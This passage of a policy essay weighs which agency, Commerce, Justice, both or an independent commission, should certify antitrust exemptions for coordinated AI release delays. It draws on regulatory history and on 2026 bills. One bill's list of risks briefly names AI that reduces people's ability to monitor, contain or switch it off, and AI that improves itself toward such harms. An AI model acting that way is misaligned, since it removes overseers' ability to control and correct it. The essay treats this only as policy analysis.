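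The FAA's review of Boeing's design is a closer parallel to a certifier of safety agreements than anything in the AEC's history. Boeing applied for approval of a specific design that it understood far better than the FAA did, and the FAA relied on Boeing's account. Congress had ranked safety first more than 20 years earlier, but the FAA still didn't have enough engineers to check Boeing's work. NIST similarly lacked an expert on elliptic curves, despite its reputation for neutrality.

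### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) is the hardest case to interpret, partly because the government had created it to fix an earlier failure. Until 1982 the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, collected royalties on oil and gas from federal land, and did it so badly that the government lost several hundred million dollars a year. The Survey also shared management of offshore drilling with the Bureau of Land Management, and this split caused delays and disputes over authority.

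In 1982 Interior Secretary James Watt made the new Minerals Management Service responsible for collecting royalties, leasing the seabed to oil companies and regulating their offshore drilling. According to Carrigan, the agency kept its royalty collectors largely apart from the staff who handled leasing and regulation. In 2008, 56 percent of its accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and fewer than 1 percent in Louisiana, while 5 percent of its engineers and investigators worked in Colorado and 69 percent in Louisiana. But the officials who leased the seabed and the ones who regulated drilling belonged to the same division.

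On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. A national commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, according to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*. The commission also found that the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The article also reports that the agency lacked money, expertise and adequate rules.

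Carrigan doubts the popular explanation that MMS went easy on drillers because it wanted their royalties, since the royalty collectors worked for a different division about a thousand miles away. The collectors' main problem was too little contact with the drilling regulators. When a company corrected its production figures, the regulators did not tell the collectors, who therefore couldn't check whether the company had paid the right amount.

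Carrigan sees more danger in the link between leasing and safety. A GW Regulatory Studies Center review of the 2017 book that grew out of this research summarizes the argument. Politicians and the public pressed for more offshore drilling during the agency's last 15 years, and the pressure reached the safety regulators easily because they worked so closely with the leasing staff. On this account, the dual mandate contributed to lax regulation mainly by exposing the safety regulators to outside pressure.

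Personal ties also weakened the agency, and splitting an agency does not end such ties. Interior's inspector general found that employees in one Louisiana office had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from the companies they oversaw. One employee said almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and some had been friends with industry people all their lives.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the breakup of MMS a month after the explosion. By October 2011 three agencies had replaced it, one each for royalties, leasing and safety. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) reported that the restructuring of the new safety bureau had not dealt with long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated incidents, checked environmental compliance and decided when to punish companies. In February 2017 GAO added the restructuring to its list of government activities at high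 risk. Five years of independence had not solved the bureau's problems, but it had inherited many of them, so this doesn't prove the split was a mistake.

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum put leasing and safety back together in a new Marine Minerals Administration. His order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, cites duplicated management and the extra work of coordinating the two bureaus. It attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to failures by companies and says that reviews did not blame the organization of MMS, but it omits the national commission's criticism of the agency's built-in incentive. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports warnings from former investigators that the merger could weaken safety oversight.

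The order keeps royalty collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. If Carrigan is right, Interior has kept apart the two functions that interfered with each other least and reunited the two that exposed the agency to political pressure. The merger also fits a cycle Carrigan described years earlier, in which governments combine agencies to improve coordination, break them up after a scandal, and may combine them again once coordination problems return.

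### Export control inside Commerce

Commerce has its own history of separating the two roles. In the early 1980s its International Trade Administration promoted exports and also licensed those that could help an enemy. Senator Jake Garn and other critics thought an agency devoted to selling American goods would not guard technology carefully, and Garn wanted to move licensing to a new office outside the department.

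Congress chose a smaller change. A 1985 law gave export control its own under secretary within Commerce, and in October 1987 the department moved the work into a separate Bureau of Export Administration, which became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2002. The Commerce secretary remained in charge of both promotion and control, so in 2026 the same official could seek foreign customers for American AI and order Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its models.

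Between 1985 and 1990, both before and after the 1987 separation, Commerce approved 771 licenses for exports to Iraq, worth about $1.5 billion. In 1991 the department's inspector general found that officials in the new bureau had altered license records before giving them to Congress, so that some trucks designed for military use appeared to be commercial. However, the White House also wanted good relations with Iraq for most of this period, so a completely independent licensing agency might have approved many of the same exports.

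A 1994 case shows that other agencies' agreement can provide little protection. McDonnell Douglas, an American aircraft manufacturer, wanted to sell machine tools to a Chinese state company, supposedly to build airliners. Commerce granted the licenses after consulting the Defense, State and Energy departments and the government's arms control agency, and attached conditions on how the buyer could use the equipment. GAO reported in 1996 that several of the tools had gone to a factory that made military aircraft and missiles. The reviewing agencies had all relied on much the same information, most of it from the companies, so consulting more agencies did not prevent the diversion.

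Since 1995 the Defense, State and Energy departments have been able to review any license application to Commerce and appeal Commerce's decision. A department that does not respond within 30 days counts as having no objection, much as the Attorney General does under the 1982 Act.

Later reviews criticized BIS's performance more than its place in the department. GAO found in 2006 that BIS had not systematically evaluated whether its controls on products with both civilian and military uses were working. In a December 2023 review, Representative Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused BIS of still being too willing to approve technology exports to China. Exporters have often complained instead that its rules are slow and lose them sales to foreign competitors. There is no agreement on how many licenses a good agency would refuse, so neither complaint settles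 whether the separation worked.

### How far this applies to a certifier

The AEC, the FAA and MMS are famous because something went wrong. Agencies that promote and regulate an industry for decades without trouble rarely draw hearings, so these three histories show how a dual mandate can fail but not how often. Carrigan's study of 144 agencies is a better guide to frequency, though an agency that scores 48 out of 100 will not necessarily have a disaster.

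A certifier would also make far fewer decisions. Interior carries out about 12,000 offshore inspections a year, and nobody outside the department can follow them all. An AI certifier, like the export certificate program, might receive only a handful of applications a year, so Congress, rivals and journalists could examine every decision. Each application would need an answer by a deadline, so the certifier could not neglect judging altogether, as the official in the multitask example does. But an agency can meet a deadline with a superficial review. In 2009, without a detailed environmental study, MMS approved BP's plan for the well that later blew out.

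The older cases also differ in that reactor builders, aircraft makers and drillers were asking for permission to go ahead, so an official who wanted the industry to grow had a reason to approve. An official with the same goal would have a reason to reject a coordinated delay. The cases therefore support the general worry that promoting an industry distorts an agency's judgment of it, but they are poor evidence that Commerce would be too lenient with coordinated delays.

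These precedents apply more directly to an agreement that helps the industry grow, such as a common security standard that happens to exclude a cheaper competitor. Commerce would then have the same reason to approve the agreement that the Atomic Energy Commission had to approve a new reactor.

Requiring a second agency's consent is supposed to correct this kind of bias. Biber calls this arrangement "agency as regulator" and thinks it can be the most effective way to make an agency take a neglected goal seriously. The best example is the Endangered Species Act, which requires other federal agencies to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about projects that could harm a protected species. A 1993 study counted more than 73,000 consultations over five years. About 130 ended in a finding that the project would jeopardize a species, and 18 led to the project's termination.

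Those numbers may make the Fish and Wildlife Service look more timid than it was, because some agencies probably changed their plans before they consulted it. Still, critics do accuse it of understating harm. In the 1970s the law stopped a nearly finished dam that had cost more than $110 million, though Congress later exempted the dam. Litigation over the northern spotted owl helped force the Forest Service to cut logging sharply. In both cases citizens went to court to enforce the law, and Biber thinks the consent requirement would have been much weaker without their lawsuits. The 1982 Act lets a rival challenge a certificate in court, but after *Horizons v. Baldrige* the judge will mostly defer to the government.

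The requirement that the Attorney General concur also doesn't help if Commerce's promotional duty makes it too quick to refuse. Justice can block Commerce's approval of a cartel, but has no power to compel approval of a sound delay. The developers would have to appeal to the courts, and even a successful appeal might come after the reason for the delay had passed.

Requiring both departments to consent can also make it unclear which one is responsible for what. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should make each task one worker's job, and the machine tools case suggests why this matters when several agencies review one application. If Commerce and Justice both had to sign a general finding that the 60-day agreement was in the public interest, each might assume the other had checked the difficult part. It would be safer to make one department responsible for a written finding on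 whether the cyber test measured a real danger, and the other for a written finding on whether 60 days did more harm to competition than 40.

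## How current bills and proposals divide the decision

As of early December 2026, no bill in Congress appears to make Commerce the certifier of safety agreements. The main exemption bill would let developers judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies and defend that judgment if sued. Three other bills would create an AI regulator inside Commerce, but it would judge AI models rather than agreements between their developers.

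### The collaboration bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the same bill in the House. This collaboration bill would protect companies that share information about certain AI risks or help each other deal with them. It would also protect companies that agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI to reduce those risks. The bill lists six:

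- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organization that one of them controls, steals, distills, develops or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health and safety.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor it, contain it or switch it off.
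- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
- AI is open to theft or misuse that either creates a substantial risk of these harms or benefits one of the four countries.

The 60-day agreement fits the entry on cyber weapons fairly well, but an agreement to delay a chatbot because it was bad for teenagers would probably not qualify.

Before starting the hold, the three developers would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval, and the bill has no waiting period, so they could start the hold the same day instead of waiting a long time for a certificate.

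The companies would take on more risk in return. If subscribers sued, the companies would have to prove that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. Under the bill's definition, other purposes could play no more than an insubstantial part. If a product manager at the slowest of the three companies had written an email welcoming the chance to catch up, the plaintiffs would argue that catching up was a substantial part of the purpose. If the jury agreed, the companies would owe treble damages. The bill contains none of the terms that protect defendants in private suits under the 1982 Act, such as single damages and a presumption in the defendant's favor. A cautious general counsel might still advise against the hold.

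The bill also has no test for whether a hold is longer than necessary. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the hold if the companies failed to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the hold was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Since those risks include dangerous AI development by China, the government could argue that the hold would give Chinese developers two months to catch up. But it could not stop a sincere hold because 20 days would have been enough and the other 40 greatly harmed subscribers. The extra days might make a court doubt the companies' motives, but the bill does not assign anyone to decide whether the added safety is worth the lost competition.

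Outsiders would have trouble judging this because the notices would be exempt from public disclosure and the government could use them only in connection with an injunction. A fourth developer, for example, might never see one. The Justice Department could probably ask the AI center for advice on whether to go to court, but the bill doesn't require the department to ask or the center to answer.

Just Security argues that the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. That is probably true of crude cartels, which would struggle to prove that they had no commercial purpose. The bill expressly excludes price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets from its protection for information sharing, but not from its protection for coordinated delays. The purpose test is therefore the main safeguard against abuse of the protection for delays.

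A one-page summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) mostly presents the bill as a response to distillation. It reports that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Google, the advocacy group Encode AI and several trade associations support the bill. The summary refers to delays only as "coordinated action", so a member of Congress who read only the summary might not realize that the bill covers them.

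Just Security explains that developers could slow distillation by delaying a powerful model's general release and giving only trusted partners access at first. This works poorly if one company does it alone, because a Chinese laboratory needs access to only one of several comparable American models. An agreement to restrict all of them might slow distillation for a while, but it would also look like an output restraint.

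The House sent its version to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy (2026), a bill-tracking service, had recorded no further House action by late August. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The June amendment and the defense bill

Latta had drafted a similar exemption a month earlier as an addition to a larger bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) has nearly the same list of risks and the same burden of proof, but it differs in three ways that matter for a coordinated delay.

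The amendment would have required developers to notify the FTC as well as the Attorney General. It protected exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating a delay, while the July bill explicitly protects agreements to delay. A company's lawyers might have worried that the amendment covered those exchanges but not the agreement itself.

Companies would have had no exemption if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". This is close to certification in reverse, because companies could have begun a hold without permission but lost their protection if an agency later made such a finding. The government could have objected to a sincere hold that was too long, but the companies would have been less secure.

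The July bill dropped the FTC's role and the test of unreasonable harm. Under it, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who said everyone should be suspicious of the companies' request, would not receive the notice.

Latta introduced a separate bill in July, which suggests that his amendment had not succeeded. The narrow exemption that senators had secured in the annual defense bill may not have succeeded either. By September Gold was describing it as something they had sought, so it had probably run into trouble in later negotiations. Neither Latta's amendment nor his July bill gave Commerce a role in the decision.

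### A regulator in Commerce

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give Commerce much more power over AI. All three would create a regulator in the department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

| Bill | Sponsors | What the regulator could do | Who would test models |
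|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Rep. Lori Trahan | Oversee evaluations and block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Decide whether a developer may release an advanced model | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Set safety standards, block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

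The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) announced an outline of the sponsors' plans on 19 November. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

Hashim and colleagues' short comparison of the three bills mentions neither an antitrust exemption nor a power to certify agreements between developers, though it could have left out a minor provision. If a bill contains no exemption, developers should assume that ordinary antitrust law still applies, because courts rarely infer an exemption that Congress did not write.

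But these bills could make some exemptions unnecessary. If the MONITOR Act's regulator withheld approval of a model for 60 days, the developer would be obeying the law and would not need its rivals' consent. The SAFE AI Act goes further and would let the AI center make companies "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Such a limit could do much of what a coordinated delay is meant to do and also bind a fourth developer.

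Developers would still have reasons to make their own agreements. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. Even after the regulator was operating, three companies might want to hold back a model for 60 days when the government required only 30. Antitrust law would still apply to an agreement to wait the extra 30 days.

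If Congress made this regulator the certifier as well, Commerce would no longer depend on developers' goodwill for access to their models. But a developer would then need Commerce's approval for both its next model and its agreement with rivals. An official could hint that a model would be approved faster if its developer joined the 60-day agreement. The fourth developer might then sign a supposedly voluntary agreement that it thought was unfair.

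An exemption law could borrow some definitions from the original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk partly by size: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The collaboration bill has no such figures, so its categories could cover fairly small dangers. A size threshold would exclude more weak claims, but a certifier would have to estimate the damage from an attack that had not happened.

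The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the July version would require any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. A certifier could check an application against these records, but it would have the fewest records on the smaller developers that are most likely to object to an agreement among large ones.

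Congress has also considered having the AI center only find facts. According to the Office of Congressman George Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the center to track how well AI systems can develop later AI models on their own. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Another agency could use the center's findings to judge a coordinated delay, so Commerce would not have to make the final decision.

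### The case for no exemption

Some critics would reject choosing any certifier. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They propose instead to structure safety talks as an interim measure until there is real leadership in Washington. Separating talks from an exemption is useful because companies may need a safe way to talk long before they need permission to hold back a product.

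Current law leaves companies some room for careful talks. A neutral chair could set the agenda, and antitrust lawyers could attend and stop any discussion of prices or launch dates. Each company could then decide alone how to act on what it had learned, but this arrangement cannot bind them to a 60-day hold.

Official guidance is a less drastic alternative. According to Just Security, the RAND Corporation, the Council on Strategic Risks and scholars at two free-market think tanks were among those who asked the Justice Department and the FTC to address AI collaboration. The Trump administration also showed some sympathy for narrower cooperation when it promised in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against distillation. Its later "moat-digging" remark, which Law360 reported, was a response to a much broader request.

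Guidance would be quick and easy to correct, but it would not stop a case like *Buist v. Anthropic*. That case could still strengthen the argument against an exemption, because companies would have much less need for a certificate if the court judged a safety delay under the rule of reason and took the delay's benefits seriously.

The skeptics' strongest argument is that most cooperation does not need a certifier. Congress could automatically protect companies that share test results, as it did in 2015 for those that share cyber threat information, and require certification only for coordinated delays and other limits on output. Researchers could then warn each other about a flaw the day they found it, and the certifier could concentrate on the few agreements that might cost consumers a lot of money.

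### Four certifiers for the 60-day agreement

Suppose that Congress does want someone to approve coordinated delays in advance, and the three developers apply with their 60-day agreement.

If Commerce decided alone, the developers would deal with only one department. The AI center could run the cyber test, but Commerce would need to hire economists to determine whether a 40-day hold would do less harm, and no other agency would have to agree with their conclusion. The center might also have an interest in the result, because a hold meant to give the government longer access to unreleased models would give the center's testers more time.

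The Justice Department could instead decide alone, after receiving a written report on the test from the AI center. Its antitrust lawyers and economists are better prepared to choose between 40 days and 60. But if the center reported that defenders needed between 30 and 90 days, the department would have to pick a number, and its staff, who spend their careers challenging output restraints, might choose 30 or refuse the hold. They could also ignore the report, though a duty to publish it and explain any disagreement with it would make that harder to do quietly.

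Requiring both departments to agree, as the 1982 Act does, would let each correct the other. Commerce might find that many power companies need 60 days to install updates, while Justice finds that the harm to subscribers rises sharply after day 40, when one of the developers had planned its launch. The departments could then certify a 40-day hold and allow 20 more days if important systems were still unprotected. But they would need a rule for deadlocks, because if failing to decide counted as a refusal, either department could block a hold by waiting.

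An independent commission could employ both kinds of expert and would have no exports to promote. But it would start without staff or access to models, and would recruit from the same small group of specialists as the AI center. It might save time by using the independent verification organizations that the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so a market for such work is already developing. If developers choose and pay the auditors, though, the commission would need to test some models itself to check their work. It would also need a duty to consider the harm that delay can cause, or it might become as cautious as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did after Three Mile Island.

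### One hundred applications

A made-up example shows what a second agency's consent can and cannot achieve. Suppose developers submit 100 applications, 70 for sound agreements and 30 for harmful ones. Commerce would approve 90 percent of the sound agreements and 50 percent of the harmful ones. Justice would approve 80 percent and 30 percent, respectively.

| Who decides | Sound agreements approved, out of 70 | Harmful agreements approved, out of 30 |
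|---|---|---|
| Commerce alone | 63 | 15 |
| Justice alone | 56 | 9 |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 50.4 | 4.5 |
| Both, if their errors overlap fully | 56 | 9 |

If the two departments' errors are independent, Justice is equally likely to misjudge an agreement whether or not Commerce misjudged it. Commerce would approve 15 harmful agreements, and Justice would approve 30 percent of those, or 4.5. Both would approve 70 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 50.4 sound agreements.

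If Justice and Commerce make exactly the same errors, every harmful agreement that gets past Justice also gets past Commerce. Applicants would then do twice the paperwork, with no more protection than if Justice had decided alone.

Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. Let c and j be the two agencies' approval rates, and let λ measure the overlap, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for full overlap. A simple estimate of the share of agreements that pass is

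λ × min(c, j) + (1 − λ) × c × j

With λ at 0.5, about 53 sound and 7 harmful agreements would pass.

Two agencies could also do better than they would with independent errors if each were good at catching what the other missed. In the best case for the public, Commerce would refuse every harmful agreement that Justice wrongly approved, and none of the 30 would pass. If the two departments also wrongly refused different sound agreements, 49 of the 70 would pass. This is another argument for giving the departments different questions.

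Even with independent errors, requiring a second consent loses 5.6 more sound agreements than relying on Justice alone, while blocking 4.5 more harmful ones. The requirement is worthwhile only if approving a harmful agreement is at least 1.24 times as bad as refusing a sound one. Someone who mainly fears higher prices might accept this trade, but someone who expects that refusing an agreement to delay would lead to a major cyberattack might not.

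The share of proposed agreements that are harmful matters just as much. If 95 of the 100 agreements were sound and only five harmful, the second consent would block 0.75 harmful agreements and 7.6 sound ones, or about ten sound agreements for each harmful one. Congress would know little about this share before the program began, so it should be wary of any claim to know the right number of reviewers for certain.

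Commerce and Justice could make the same errors because both rely on the applicants' information, as several departments did in the case of the machine tools for China, and because both answer to the same president. If the White House told them to approve ten of the 30 harmful agreements, perhaps because those ten favored a friendly company, they would approve all ten plus 15 percent of the other 20, for a total of 13 instead of 4.5. If it also told them to refuse 20 of the sound agreements, 36 sound agreements would pass instead of 50.4.

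Better tests would not fix this, because the officials might already know which agreements were harmful. White House direction of the AI center therefore matters even if the Attorney General must also consent.

On the same figures, an independent commission would have to approve at least 72 percent of sound agreements and no more than 15 percent of harmful ones to do as well as two agencies whose errors are independent. It could reject more sound agreements than Justice, but it could approve only half as many harmful ones.

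The collaboration bill would have no approval stage, so all 100 agreements could begin as soon as the companies sent their notices. Companies might never send notices for many of the 30 harmful agreements, because they would have to prove that safety was the only purpose if somebody sued. The same prospect would probably deter some of the sound agreements.

### Safeguards

Published reasons would make it easier to see whether the two departments had each done their own review. If Justice and Commerce both repeated the applicants' market estimates in their findings on the 60-day agreement, Congress could ask why neither had checked them. Congress could make the reviews more independent by requiring each department to write its finding before reading the other's, and by letting Justice demand documents directly from the applicants. Both departments would have to leave out details that could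 help an attacker, but they could still publish the length of the hold, the evidence they relied on and the reason a shorter hold would not work. Officials who want to hide political pressure can write a respectable explanation, but doing so consistently over several similar cases would be harder.

Comments from rivals would provide information that neither the applicants nor the government has. The fourth developer might show that the cyber test gives high scores to models with a harmless feature that its own model has. If comments like this exposed three of the nine harmful agreements in the case of full overlap, six would pass. But the fourth developer might also oppose a sound agreement because it hoped to copy the delayed model's features or wanted the others to face more legal risk. The certifier would have to check that developer's claims as carefully as the applicants'. Rivals would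 also need to see enough of the test to comment usefully, and the collaboration bill's secret notices would not allow that.

Fixed terms are meant to protect officials who refuse a powerful company or disagree with the president. They fit an independent commission better than Commerce or Justice, where the president can dismiss the secretary and the Attorney General at will. Congress could give a fixed term to the head of the AI center, which had several leaders in 2026, but the center's findings would still pass through the secretary's office. Even a commission's independence might not last. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners before their terms ended. Staggered terms and a requirement to include both parties would not prevent such dismissals, though they would make them more visible.

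Court review helps most when the certifier has misread the law. Since 2024, judges have not had to accept an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, so the fourth developer would have some chance of persuading a court that a particular hold falls outside the exemption. Judges would probably defer to the agency on questions of fact, such as whether the cyber score predicts real attacks, much as they did in *Horizons v. Baldrige*. An ordinary case would also take longer than a 60-day hold. Congress could require a decision within two or three weeks, but the judge would then rely even more on the government's record. Challenging the standing certificate before any hold begins is more likely to help.

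Expiry dates guard against certificates that were harmful from the start or became harmful later. If certificates lasted a year and every renewal were a fresh review, the number of harmful agreements that passed under independent errors would fall from 4.5 to about 0.7, and the number of sound agreements would fall from 50.4 to 36.3. In practice the same staff would probably repeat many of their earlier judgments, good and bad, so renewal would be useful mainly if it required new evidence. For the 60-day agreement, that could include how many attacks the test had predicted, what defenders did with the time, and whether the three developers had taken customers from the fourth.

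Congress could also put an expiry date on the exemption itself. The collaboration bill has none, but its sponsors modeled it on a 2015 cybersecurity law that had one. That law lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 while Congress argued about government funding, and companies lost its protection for sharing information about cyber threats. A similar lapse in the middle of a 60-day hold could force the developers to choose between releasing a dangerous model and facing an antitrust suit. An AI law could avoid this by protecting any hold already under way until it ended.
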